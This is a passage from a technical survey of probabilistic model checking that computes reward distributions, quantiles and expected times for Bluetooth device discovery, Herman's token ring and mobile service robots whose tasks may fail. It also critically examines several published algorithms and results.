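| 4 | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 84.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 100% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
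| 7 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A receiver has a 45.5% chance of sending two replies without sleeping, compared with 25% (0.5 × 0.5) if the two events were independent. A receiver that sends its first reply without sleeping has a 91% chance of doing so again.

The trains explain the difference. At a random start, the receiver's frequency is in the current train half the time, because a train contains 16 of the 32 frequencies. But a receiver that has just heard a message must be on a frequency in the train. It listens next on the neighbouring frequency, less than a tenth of a second later, and for 15 of the 16 frequencies in a train, that neighbour is also in the train. This would give a 94% chance of success, but the actual figure is slightly lower because the train or the receiver's frequency sometimes changes during the back-off.

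The shortcut therefore overestimates the discovery time. It gives an average of about 2.5 sleeps instead of 1.4, which adds roughly two thirds of a second to a process that takes less than a second. Other simplifications underestimate the time. Duflot and colleagues note that two earlier analyses assumed a single fixed sequence of all 32 frequencies. In that model the receiver never needs to sleep, which removes the main source of delay.

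### What version 1.2 improved

In version 1.1, the receiver hears a first message, backs off for a random time, then listens again and answers only the second. In version 1.2, it also answers the first message, which takes only two extra slots. One reply in version 1.1 therefore takes about as long as two in version 1.2, and the two columns in the table are nearly identical.

For a single reply, most of the benefit of the change is in the maximum wait, which a comparison of average times would miss. The maximum number of sleeps falls from eight to four, which cuts the longest wait from a little over 5 seconds to 2.57 seconds. The average number of sleeps falls only from about 1.4 to 1.2, which saves about 0.15 seconds. The computer magazine eWeek also reported that the new version halved the maximum wait, from 10 seconds to 5.

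### Energy

Duflot and colleagues computed only times in the first version of the study, from 2004. In the 2006 version, they added the receiver's energy use, which required changing only the rewards. The receiver uses 100 milliwatts while it listens or replies and 50 milliwatts while it sleeps or backs off. The sender's power doesn't change during discovery, so its energy use follows directly from the times.

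The energy distribution looks much like the time distribution, with one peak for each number of sleeps. This follows from the inputs, since the receiver uses about 1 millijoule to listen and 31 to sleep in a failed attempt. Reducing the standby power or the number of failed attempts would therefore save more energy than shortening the listening window.

Duflot and colleagues present these results only as graphs, and the energy scale doesn't match the stated inputs. Drawing 50 milliwatts for 2.57 seconds uses nearly 0.13 joules, but the labels on the one-reply graph stop at 0.06. The pattern in the graphs is more trustworthy than the absolute values, so the study gives no reliable figure for the best or worst case.

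### The slowest one per cent

A designer also has to decide how long the sender should keep trying, which depends on how long the slowest discoveries take and how many failures are acceptable. The average and worst-case times are not enough to make this choice. Duflot and colleagues provided some of the missing information by plotting the probability of success within each time bound, again with all initial states equally likely.

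For one reply, this gives the full distribution because each initial state has one exact time. The slowest 1% of discoveries all involve four sleeps and take between 2.56 and 2.57 seconds, so the worst case is a good estimate of the 0.99-quantile.

The two-reply curve is less complete because it shows how the *expected* time varies between initial states and leaves out the variation that the back-off causes from any one state. The back-off has a standard deviation of only 23 milliseconds, so the omission matters little unless the back-off changes the number of sleeps. Going by the table, the slowest 1% involve six to eight sleeps and take about 4.6 seconds on average, nearly five times the overall mean.

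In *Bluetooth Inquiry Time Characterization and Selection*, Peterson, Baldwin and Kharoufeh (2006) derived formulas for the distribution of inquiry time. They considered receivers that listen every 1.28 seconds instead of every 0.64, so their times aren't comparable with those above. Under version 1.1, a sender finds 99% of the devices in range within 5.12 seconds, half the 10.24 seconds that the standard recommended. Under version 1.2, 3.84 seconds are enough, or 1.28 in a faster listening mode. Stopping earlier saves power and reduces interference with nearby networks.

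Discovery could take much longer in practice. *Maximizing Transfer Opportunities in DTNs* (Liberatore, Levine and colleagues, 2006), a paper on networks whose devices are only briefly in range of each other, gives a figure of up to tens of seconds for two radios to discover each other. In the PRISM model, one device is already sending and the other is already listening. The model therefore leaves out the delay that may occur when each device has to do both and the two send or listen at the same time.

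## The full distribution for Herman's token ring

For two replies, the Bluetooth study gives only a mean for each starting state. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues describe a method that computes the reward's whole distribution in a DTMC. One of their test models is Herman's ring, a protocol from 1990 with very short rules. Its worst-case recovery time was an open problem for 25 years, but the smallest ring is easy to work through by hand.

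### How the ring recovers

In a token ring, processes arranged in a circle take turns holding a token, which lets the holder do something that only one process may do at a time. A fault, such as corrupted memory, can leave the ring with several tokens. Herman's protocol is self-stabilising, which means the ring returns to a single token from any configuration without outside help.

Each of the N processes stores one bit and can read the bit of the process before it. It has a token if the two bits are equal. All processes update their bits at the same moment:

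- A process with a token chooses its new bit at random, 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
- A process without a token copies the bit of the process before it.

The random choice is necessary because the processes are identical. If all bits started equal and every process followed the same fixed rule, the processes would all make the same change at every step, and the ring would have N tokens forever.

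N must be odd. On one trip round the ring, the bit changes an even number of times, so an odd number of processes have a token and the last token can't disappear.

With a fair coin (p = 0.5), each token is equally likely to stay where it is or move to the next process. When two tokens land on the same process, both vanish. Each step has a reward of 1, so X is the number of steps until one token is left.

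### The slowest starting point

Suppose the ring has three tokens, and the gaps between them are a, b and c, which add up to N. When a token moves, it shortens the gap ahead and lengthens the gap behind. Averaging over the eight possible combinations of moves shows that the product abc falls by N/4 per step. The quantity 4abc/N therefore falls by 1 per step on average, and it reaches 0 when two tokens meet. It follows that the mean recovery time is

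$$E(X) = \frac{4abc}{N},$$

a formula that McIver and Morgan published in 2005. It is largest when the tokens are evenly spaced, where it equals 4N²/27 if N is a multiple of 3.

McIver and Morgan conjectured that no configuration is slower than this, however many tokens it has. Although a ring with 21 tokens needs ten collisions to recover and a ring with three needs only one, crowded tokens collide quickly, and the last three are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

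Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, checked the conjecture with PRISM for every odd N from 3 to 21. They allowed every combination of bits as an initial state and used the same kind of filter as the Bluetooth study to find the largest mean. These are some of their results:

| Processes | States | Transitions | Largest mean (PRISM) | 4N²/27 |
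|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 9 | 512 | 19,684 | 12.000 | 12.000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 14,348,908 | 33.333 | 33.333 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 129,140,164 | 42.352 | 42.815 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 10,460,353,204 | 65.331 | 65.333 |

In every ring, the slowest configurations had three tokens spaced as evenly as possible. With 21 processes, the largest mean was 65.3 steps from three tokens, 63.2 from five and 61.2 from seven. A ring of 17 processes can't be divided into three equal gaps, so its largest mean is slightly below 4N²/27. It matches 4abc/N for gaps a, b and c of 6, 6 and 5.

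The results for ten ring sizes are good evidence for the conjecture, but they don't prove it for other sizes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues noted that a comprehensive analysis would need tools that handle an arbitrary N. The best proven upper bound at the time was about 0.64N², more than four times the conjectured value of 0.148N².

*Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (Bruna, Grigore and colleagues, 2015) settled the question for all N. The proof uses a nonnegative function V of the configuration that falls by at least 1 per step on average until the ring is stable. The mean recovery time from any configuration is then at most the value of V there. For three tokens, 4abc/N is such a function. For more tokens, the paper constructs a polynomial in the gaps and proves that it never exceeds 4N²/27. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) presents this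 result as a notable example of a conjecture that model checking supported long before anyone could prove it.

The recovery time again varies widely around its mean. *Three tokens in Herman's algorithm* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2012) derives its exact distribution from any three-token configuration. From evenly spaced tokens on a ring of nine, the mean is 12 steps, and the formula gives a median of 10 and a 0.9-quantile of 23, so one recovery in ten takes about twice the mean or longer.

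They also proved that, among three-token configurations, even spacing gives the lowest chance of recovery for every time limit. Their experiments suggested that this also holds for more tokens. If so, a designer could find the worst-case quantile and CVaR, as well as the worst-case mean, by analysing a single initial configuration.

*On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) shows that the mean recovery time grows only in proportion to N, instead of N², if a fixed number of bits are corrupted. Corrupting one bit in a stable ring creates at most two new tokens, and they are next to each other. One gap is then 1, so the formula for three tokens gives a mean of 4bc/N, which is less than N. On a ring of 21, the mean is at most about 19 steps, compared with 65 in the worst case.

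### A biased coin

Herman's protocol leaves p open, and a fair coin seems the natural choice. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that it gives the smallest worst-case mean on rings of up to nine processes, but that a biased coin is better on the larger rings they tested:

| Processes | Worst-case mean, fair coin | Lowest worst-case mean found | At p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 17.45 | 16.60 | 0.29 |
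| 13 | 24.62 | 22.50 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 33.33 | 30.43 | 0.26 |

Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 makes no difference, so p = 0.74 is as good as p = 0.26. For 15 processes, the bias cuts the time by about 9%. With a biased coin, the slowest configuration no longer always has three tokens, so the 4N²/27 theorem doesn't apply.

This result depends on how tokens move in the model. Some analyses assume that each token moves on with probability p, whatever the bits are. This is equivalent to Herman's rule for a fair coin, but with a biased coin, a token's chance of moving under Herman's rule depends on the bits around it. Under the simpler assumption, the mean from three tokens is abc/(p(1 − p)N), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so a bias only slows the ring down. An engineer who modelled the ring this way would miss the improvement.

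Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried values of p one by one, so they could not guarantee that they had found the best. A later method built on Storm finds the optimum to a chosen precision. It divides the range of p into intervals and computes the mean time at the midpoint of each. The smallest of these means is an upper bound on the optimum. To get a lower bound for an interval, the method replaces the chain with an MDP that allows either end value of the interval in each state. The MDP's minimum mean is no higher than the mean for any single p in the interval used in all states. The method discards every interval whose lower bound is above the smallest midpoint mean, halves the others and repeats.

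For 15 processes, this search also gives p ≈ 0.26 for the slowest initial configuration. But if all initial configurations are equally likely, the best p is about 0.31.

### The forward algorithm

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues compute the distribution of X by following probability forward from the initial state. After each step, their algorithm stores the probability of every pair (s, i), where s is a state of the product model and i is the reward accumulated so far. The user chooses an accuracy ε, and the program proceeds as follows:

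1. It searches the graph for groups of states that a run can never leave and that contain no target state. A run that enters one of these groups has failed, so X = ∞.
2. It puts probability 1 on the pair (initial state, 0).
3. It moves all unfinished probability forward by one step. If the pair (s, i) has probability w, then w · P(s, s′) goes to the pair (s′, i + r(s)). Probability that has reached a target stays where it is, and probability that enters a failing group is added to Pr(X = ∞).
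4. It adds up the probability that is still undecided, meaning that it has neither reached a target nor failed. If this is more than ε, it goes back to step 3.
5. For each reward i, it adds up the probabilities of all pairs (s, i).

The delivery robot may be back at the dock after four steps having used either 4 or 14 units of charge, so its state alone doesn't determine how much it has used. In Herman's ring, the reward equals the number of steps, so all runs still undecided after a given number of steps have the same total.

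The smallest ring has three processes. If all three bits are equal, every process has a token and chooses a new bit at random. Two of the eight outcomes, 000 and 111, leave the bits equal again. Each of the other six leaves exactly one token. The ring therefore stays unstable with probability 1/4 per step, and

$$\Pr(X = x) = \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{x-1}.$$

The mean is 4/3, which agrees with 4N²/27, and the variance is 4/9. The mode is 1. Since 75% of runs recover within one step and 93.75% within two, the 0.9-quantile is 2.

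With ε = 0.001, the algorithm stops after five steps, when the undecided probability is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.00098:

| x | True Pr(X = x) | Computed Pr(X = x) | Undecided after x steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75000 | 0.75000 | 0.25000 |
| 2 | 0.18750 | 0.18750 | 0.06250 |
| 3 | 0.04688 | 0.04688 | 0.01563 |
| 4 | 0.01172 | 0.01172 | 0.00391 |
| 5 | 0.00293 | 0.00391 | 0.00098 |
| 6 | 0.00073 | 0 | |
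| 7 or more | 0.00024 | 0 | |

The computed value at 5 is too high because the algorithm's last step counts the undecided runs as if they had all just finished.

### What ε guarantees

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues write μ(i) for the true probability of reward i and μ̂(i) for the computed one, and give the guarantee

$$\mu(i) \le \hat\mu(i) \le \mu(i) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } i.$$

The left half is wrong. In the example, μ(6) is 0.00073 but μ̂(6) is 0. The left half also contradicts the paper's next sentence, which allows up to ε of true probability beyond the largest computed value. The algorithm misplaces at most ε of the probability, so each computed probability can be too high or too low by at most ε. The same bound applies to the probability of any range of values, such as Pr(X ≤ 10).

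The computed Pr(X ≤ x) is never too low for a finite x, because the computation counts an undecided run at its reward so far, which can only grow. The computed α-quantile is therefore never too high, and the true α-quantile lies between it and the computed quantile at level α + ε. For the three-process ring, both ends of this range are 2, so the true quantile is 2.

For the delivery robot, stopping early gives the wrong 0.9-quantile. With ε = 0.001, the algorithm stops after 12 steps, when 0.00098 of the probability is still undecided, and counts that probability at 11 or 12 units. This raises the computed Pr(X ≤ 12) from 0.8991 to 0.9001, so the computed 0.9-quantile is 12 units instead of 13. Computing the quantile at level 0.901 as well would reveal the problem, because that quantile is 13.

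For averages, ε alone gives no guarantee, because a small probability can be attached to a very large reward. Even the three-process ring has errors larger than ε:

| Statistic | True value | Computed with ε = 0.001 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3333 | 1.3320 | 0.0013 |
| Variance | 0.4444 | 0.4327 | 0.0117 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 2.8333 | 2.8203 | 0.0130 |

To bound the error in the mean, one needs a bound on how much reward the undecided runs still have to accumulate. If u is the undecided probability and M is at least the mean remaining reward from every undecided state, then for a task that is certain to finish

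$$0 \le E(X) - E(\hat X) \le uM,$$

where X̂ has the computed distribution. The theorem of Bruna and colleagues supplies M = 4N²/27 for Herman's ring with a fair coin. For N = 3, the bound is 0.00098 · 4/3 = 0.0013, which is exactly the error. For N = 21, M is about 65, so ε = 0.001 guarantees the mean only to within 0.065. To get within 0.001, the user would have to set ε to about 0.000015.

The corresponding bound for CVaR at level α is uM/(1 − α), because CVaR averages over only a 1 − α share of runs. At level 0.9, the possible error is ten times as large as for the mean. The variance also requires a bound on the second moment of the remaining reward.

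Few models come with a theorem like this, but the method behind it works more widely. If a non-negative function V of the states falls by at least r(s) on average in one step from every unfinished state s, then V(s) is an upper bound on the mean remaining reward from s. A program can check a proposed V by going through the transitions once. If the user wants only the mean, solving the linear equations directly is simpler.

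The published algorithm has another problem, which matters only for tasks that can fail. It calculates the undecided probability as the probability of not having reached a target minus the probability of having failed. At each step, it recalculates the first probability without the runs that failed earlier, but the second still includes them, so it subtracts those failures twice.

Suppose each step finishes the task with probability 0.4, ends in failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. After three steps, 12.5% of runs are undecided, but the algorithm as printed computes 0.15 − 0.175, which is negative, and stops. It stops at the same point for any ε below 0.15, so a smaller ε doesn't help. The fix is to add up only the probability on states that are neither targets nor failed. The error doesn't affect Herman's ring, because the ring always recovers.

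### When the forward method is fast

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues timed the forward algorithm on DTMCs from PRISM's benchmark collection and compared it with distributional value iteration, which works backwards and computes a distribution for every state. EGL is a protocol for signing contracts, and the letters in the first column are size parameters. The last two columns show how much value iteration's results differ from the forward algorithm's.

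| Model | States | Transitions | Forward algorithm | Value iteration | Difference in mean | Difference in CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGL, N=8, L=3 | 5.4 million | 5.5 million | 1 s | 439 s | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| EGL, N=8, L=4 | 7.5 million | 7.6 million | 1 s | 897 s | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| EGL, N=8, L=5 | 9.6 million | 9.7 million | 1 s | 4,345 s | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Leader election, N=8, K=5 | 2.7 million | 3.1 million | 2 s | 41 s | 0.0% | 0.0% |
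| Leader election, N=10, K=4 | 9.4 million | 10 million | 15 s | 577 s | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Leader election, N=8, K=6 | 12 million | 13 million | 9 s | 163 s | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Herman, N=13 | 8,200 | 1.6 million | 14 s | 4 s | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Herman, N=15 | 33,000 | 14 million | 190 s | 57 s | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Herman, N=17 | 130,000 | 130 million | 2,369 s | 1,234 s | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The number of states is a poor guide to the running time. The largest contract-signing model has over 70 times as many states as the largest ring, yet the forward algorithm takes a second on that model and about 40 minutes on the ring.

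Elsayed-Aly and colleagues say the forward algorithm is fast on the first two families because it handles only the states that runs can occupy at the current step, while value iteration has to compute a distribution for every state. The models' structure probably helps too, since they have little more than one transition per state and probability therefore spreads slowly through them.

In Herman's ring, a configuration with k tokens has 2ᵏ possible successors. The model with 17 processes has nearly 1,000 transitions per state on average. If the ring starts with many tokens, each step of the forward algorithm may have to process most of the model's 129 million transitions.

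It also needs many steps. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues point to the much wider range of rewards in these models, and the formula from *Three tokens in Herman's algorithm* shows how slowly the tail shrinks. From three tokens, the probability that the ring is still unstable eventually falls at each step by a factor of

$$1 - \tfrac12\left(1 - \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{N}\right).$$

The per-step decay factor of the undecided probability is 0.25 for three processes and 0.966 for 17. Reducing that probability by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes five steps with three processes and about 200 with 17.

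Value iteration also passes through the model repeatedly, but it stops when the distributions change very little between passes, which doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. It is faster on the rings, but its results have errors of up to about 1%. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the stopping rule. The upper limit on rewards, which they set to 140 for the largest ring, may also contribute, since about 1.3% of runs from that ring's slowest configuration take more than 140 steps.

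Value iteration has a further advantage if a fault could leave the ring in any of its 131,072 configurations, because one run gives the distribution for each of them. The forward algorithm would need a separate run for each configuration, although configurations that are equivalent by symmetry could share one.

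## Service robots whose tasks may fail

A service robot in a busy building may never finish its task because it finds a door locked or gets stuck in a crowd, whereas Herman's ring always recovers and the delivery robot always gets back to its dock. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a planning system for such robots, which ran for months in offices and a care home. For each task, the system computes a policy, along with the probability that the robot completes the task and the expected time it takes. The expected time is the difficult part, because the usual definition makes it infinite if the task can fail.

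### One fault makes the mean infinite

Suppose the delivery robot has a 1% chance of a fatal fault at the shelf. Otherwise it finds the aisle clear or blocked in the same proportions as before, so the probabilities are now 0.891 for clear, 0.099 for blocked and 0.01 for broken. A robot that breaks down never completes the task, so X = ∞ on those runs.

| Statistic | No fault | 1% chance of a fault |
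|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9-quantile | 13 | 13 |
| 0.99-quantile | 16 | ∞ |
| Mean | 5 | ∞ |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 14.01 | ∞ |

The mode and the lower quantiles don't change, because they don't depend on how large X is on the worst 1% of runs. The 0.99-quantile is infinite because only 99% of trips succeed and no finite battery is large enough for every successful trip. CVaR is infinite at every level because it averages over the worst runs, which always include some failures.

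PRISM's documentation describes the infinite mean as a design choice, made because a run that never reaches its target will usually accumulate reward forever. This is true of time, but not of battery charge used if a broken robot switches itself off.

An infinite mean doesn't help in choosing a policy, because a policy that fails on 1% of trips and one that fails on half of them both have a mean of ∞.

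### A map with probabilities from the robot's own logs

In the system of Lacerda and colleagues, the designer marks places on the robot's map and links neighbouring ones. Each link becomes an action in an MDP, with a random outcome. In one of their examples, a robot tries to go from v3 to v4 at nine in the morning. It arrives with probability 0.7, ends up at v0 with probability 0.2 because it had to steer around people, and gets stuck with probability 0.1. The attempt takes 8.5 seconds on average. At lunchtime the area is more crowded, so the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.4 and the average time to 12 seconds.

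These numbers are invented for illustration, but a deployed robot can estimate its own. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees*, the robot records whether it got from one place to the next and how long it took. A statistical model uses these records to make predictions for a given time of day. The planner builds its MDP from the predictions for the time the task starts, so for a task that starts just before lunch, it uses the pre-lunch figures throughout.

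Some links pass through doors that the robot has to check first. The model records each door as unchecked, open or closed, and normally assumes that a door stays as the robot found it.

The reward for each action is its expected time. Expected times add up, so the model gives the correct mean for the whole task. But a variance or quantile computed from the same model would leave out the variation in how long each action takes.

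### Measuring progress on the automaton

If a robot has to check three offices and finds one locked, it should still check the other two. A planner that only maximises the probability of success may not send it there, because that probability is already zero. Lacerda and colleagues therefore measure how much of the task the robot has done, using the automaton that tracks the task's formula.

Each automaton state q gets a distance d(q) from completion, which is 0 in the accepting state. For the other states,

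$$d(q) = \min_{q'}\,\big[\,d(q') + h(q,q')\,\big], \qquad h(q,q') = \log_2 \frac{2^{n}}{|\delta_{q,q'}|}.$$

Here n is the number of labels in the formula, so there are 2ⁿ possible label combinations, of which |δ_{q,q′}| take the automaton from q to q′. A step counts as difficult if few combinations allow it. States from which the task can no longer succeed get a large fixed distance.

The delivery task, F (*shelf* ∧ F *dock*), has two labels, so four combinations are possible. In q₁, where only the dock remains, two of the four include *dock*, so d(q₁) = log₂(4/2) = 1. In q₀, the automaton can go directly to completion only if both labels hold, which is one combination in four and gives a distance of 2. Going through q₁ would give 2 + 1 = 3, so d(q₀) = 2.

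Progress is the reduction in distance from one step to the next. The delivery robot earns 1 for reaching the shelf and 1 for returning, so a robot that breaks down at the shelf has made half the possible progress. A step earns nothing if the automaton could later return to the earlier state, because otherwise the robot could collect the same progress repeatedly.

The shortest path from q₀ requires a place that is both shelf and dock, but the robot's model has none. Lacerda and colleagues deliberately ignore the building when they compute distances, because otherwise a locked door would make the distance infinite and no partial progress would be counted. A step's difficulty also depends on how many label combinations allow it, because of shortcuts like this one. If every automaton step counted as 1, q₀ and q₁ would be equally far from completion, and the robot would earn nothing for reaching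 the shelf.

For a task of visiting several rooms, the distance is the number of rooms left to visit. This weights all rooms equally, which may not suit a robot that checks both a server room and a broom cupboard.

### Three objectives in order

The planner then optimises three quantities, in decreasing order of priority:

1. the probability of completing the task, which it maximises;
2. the expected progress, which it maximises;
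3. the expected time until the robot can make no more progress, which it minimises.

The order of the objectives matters because optimising a lower-priority one alone can produce a bad policy. The quickest way to reach a point where no more progress is possible may be to ruin the task immediately. Maximising progress alone may favour a policy that nearly always gets close to completing the task but can never finish it. Lacerda and colleagues note that a designer who prefers partial results can swap the first two objectives.

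The time is now finite because, before solving the model, the program removes everything after the point where no more progress is possible. No time accumulates beyond that point, and any policy that maximises progress eventually reaches it, whether the task succeeds or fails.

A single value iteration handles all three objectives. For each product state, the program stores a success probability, an expected progress and an expected time. It repeatedly computes the same three numbers for each action in each state, using the values stored for the successors. If an action gives a higher probability than the stored one, the program adopts that action and all three of its numbers. If the probabilities are equal, it compares progress, and if progress is equal too, it compares time.

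The published pseudocode sets the initial time to ∞ in every state where the robot can still make progress. The delivery robot stays at its dock with probability 0.5, so the updated time there would be 1 + 0.5 · ∞ plus the shelf's share, which is still ∞ after any number of updates. Changing that line to start from a finite number larger than any realistic duration avoids this.

The paper's main example is a robot that must visit rooms v1, v6 and v18 without entering v0, which might be a fire exit:

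$$(\neg v_0\ U\ v_1) \wedge (\neg v_0\ U\ v_6) \wedge (\neg v_0\ U\ v_{18}).$$

Each door is open with probability 0.9. The direct route from the starting point carries a 20% risk of ending up in v0, so the policy takes a detour. The only remaining risk is a closed door, so the probability of success is 0.9³ = 0.729. The expected time is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 seconds when the task succeeds and 14.58 seconds when it fails. Failed runs are shorter because a robot that finds a door closed has one room fewer to visit.

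### Conditioning on success, or charging for failure

Two other common ways to get a finite number are to average over successful runs only and to add a fixed penalty for each failure. To compare them, suppose the delivery robot can also give up when it finds the aisle blocked. It then stays where it is and uses no more charge.

| | Takes the detour | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of delivery | 99% | 89.1% |
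| Mean charge, usual definition | ∞ | ∞ |
| Mean charge, successful trips only | 5 | 4 |
| Mean charge until success or failure | 4.97 | 3.78 |
| Mean with a penalty of 10 per failure | 5.07 | 4.87 |
| Mean with a penalty of 100 per failure | 5.97 | 14.68 |
| 0.9-quantile | 13 | ∞ |

The average over successful trips excludes the failures. It is 5 for the robot that takes the detour, the same as if there were no fault, and it falls to 4 if the robot abandons the trips that use a lot of charge. The mean until success or failure has a similar weakness, since a robot that stops early uses less charge. Lacerda and colleagues can minimise it safely only because they maximise the success probability first.

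They also report the average time for successful runs, but only after they have chosen the policy. On the induced DTMC this is easy to compute. If p(s) is the probability of success from state s, one deletes the states where p(s) = 0 and changes the other probabilities to

$$P'(s,s') = P(s,s')\,\frac{p(s')}{p(s)}.$$

For the delivery robot, the probability of a clear aisle becomes 0.891/0.99 = 0.9, as it was before the fault was added.

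Optimising a conditional mean directly is much harder. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, give an example in which half the runs reach the goal with reward r. In the other half, the policy can finish at once with no reward, or it can gamble, which earns 1 but fails with probability 1/2. A policy that gambles n times before finishing has the conditional mean

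$$r + \frac{n - r}{2^n + 1},$$

which is largest at n = r + 2. The best policy therefore has to count its gambles. The right number also depends on r, which a run that has started gambling can no longer earn. An algorithm that chooses each action by looking only at what can still happen will miss this.

The general problem is PSPACE-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every model is unlikely to exist. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster way to optimise conditional probabilities, but points out that optimising conditional rewards remains PSPACE-complete even in models without cycles.

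A fixed penalty for failure is easier to compute with, but it can hide how often a policy fails. In an example from *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012), one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and reaches it only half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner that minimizes expected cost could choose either.

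For the delivery robot, the best choice changes at a penalty of 12, which equals the cost of the detour. Below 12, giving up has the lower cost. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every model has such a threshold, above which the penalty leads to the same policies as maximising the success probability first and then minimising the cost of successful runs. They know of no principled way to find a sufficient penalty in advance. In their experiments, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster than optimising the two criteria in order.

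Their two-stage criterion also avoids the difficulty that Baier and colleagues describe. Once the success probability is fixed at its maximum, the conditional mean has the same denominator for every remaining policy, so minimising it becomes an ordinary problem.

The delivery robot's 0.9-quantile needs no special treatment for failures. It is infinite for the robot that gives up, because fewer than 90% of its trips succeed.

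### Solution times and deployments

A conference poster by Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, with the same title as the paper, gives model sizes and solution times for the three-room task in buildings of different sizes. The last column is for a planner that only maximises the probability of success.

| Offices in the building | States in the MDP | States in the product | Time, three objectives | Time, probability only |
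|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,206 | 33,129 | 3.3 s | 2.6 s |
| 8 | 120,285 | 393,984 | 27 s | 21 s |
| 10 | 1,338,444 | 4,408,263 | 7.5 min | 4.5 min |

The two extra objectives add little to the time except in the largest building. The growth comes mainly from the doors. Each door has three possible values, so adding two offices multiplies the number of states by at least nine.

The paper also tests weighted skipping, a more flexible method that lets the designer set a penalty for ignoring each part of a task. It could, for example, let the robot cross a forbidden area to reach an important room. But the method produces much larger models, and it ran out of memory with eight offices.

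The largest real deployment was at an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. The map had 94 places and covered more than 2,000 square metres. The robot fetched an object from one person, took it to another, and brought it back if nobody collected it. The product had only 16,672 states, and the system took less than seven seconds to build the model, solve it and prepare the policy for the robot. The same software ran at other sites for up to four months at a time.

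The delivery formula is also satisfied if the sender never turns up, or if the robot returns the object to the sender. A high probability of completing this task therefore doesn't mean that most objects reach their recipients. Checking whether they do would require a separate query on the induced DTMC.

The deployments show that the planner is fast and robust enough for everyday use, but Lacerda and colleagues don't compare predicted durations or success rates with what the robots actually did. The paper's "formal guarantees" apply only to the model, so a task predicted to take 17 seconds may not take 17 seconds in practice.

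### Adding a deadline

Two years earlier, three members of the team had worked on a problem that can't be solved using expected times. In *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2017) consider a care-home robot that has to deliver water to staff before a deadline. If it has time to spare, it can also chat with people or show them videos, earning a reward of 10 for each person's first interaction.

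Here each action has a distribution of durations instead of a single average. One short drive usually takes 15 seconds, but the area is crowded with probability 0.2, and then the drive takes 90 seconds. The mean is 30 seconds, although the drive never takes exactly that long. Whether there is time for a chat depends on how much time has passed, so the state must include the elapsed time. With a deadline of 1,200 seconds, this produces models with roughly 10 million states.

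To shrink the models, the team first solves a version without the clock, trading expected time against reward. It then deletes the actions that aren't used in any of the best trade-offs and adds the clock to what remains. This removes more than 95% of the states and at least halves the computing time. The resulting policies achieve between 73% and 99.6% of the best possible reward. The computed probability that they meet the deadline is still exact for the model, because the simplification affects only which policies the program can find.

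This study also shows a drawback of planners that put success strictly first, and so never accept even a small extra risk of failure for the sake of another goal. The policy with the highest probability of meeting the deadline skips every conversation, because each one adds a small risk of being late. The team therefore accepts 99% of the maximum probability, which allows much more interaction.

The method assumes that the robot can complete its task with certainty if it has unlimited time. The 2017 paper leaves tasks that may fail outright for future work.

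### People and robots in a vineyard

Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, plan work for two people and two robots in a Portuguese vineyard. Their costs stand for human fatigue and battery use. Jobs can fail, and the plan sets how many times each may be retried. They use two queries:

```
R{"cost"}=? [ F "done" ]
P=? [ F "success" ]
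```

The label "done" covers both success and failure, so the expected cost is always finite. As with the delivery robot, a plan that fails more often can then have a lower expected cost. A robot that identifies a vine from photographs succeeds with probability 0.97 per attempt, at a cost of 1. Allowing one retry raises the probability of success to 0.9991 but also raises the expected cost to 1.03, so a planner that only minimised cost would never allow retries. Vázquez and colleagues therefore require a success probability of at least 0.95 for the whole mission and present a range of trade-offs above that level. Three vine identifications without retries would miss this requirement, since the probability that all three succeed is 0.97³, or about 0.913.

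They wanted to compare their plans with optimal ones, but neither PRISM nor Storm could optimise these two queries together on an MDP. They had to replace the first query with the cost accumulated over 20 steps. Size was a bigger obstacle, because even with only three jobs the MDP for the full team had 270 million states, and PRISM could not solve it in the time allowed.

Their own method starts with a conventional planner, which decides who does what and ignores the possibility of failure. A search program then tries different numbers of retries, and PRISM checks the DTMC for each combination. This took a little over two minutes for the full ten-job case study. However, the first step can rule out good plans. On one small mission, the method considered only plans for the robot, while the full MDP also gave plans for a human worker, who costs more but is more likely to succeed.

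## Deadlines and energy budgets as quantile queries

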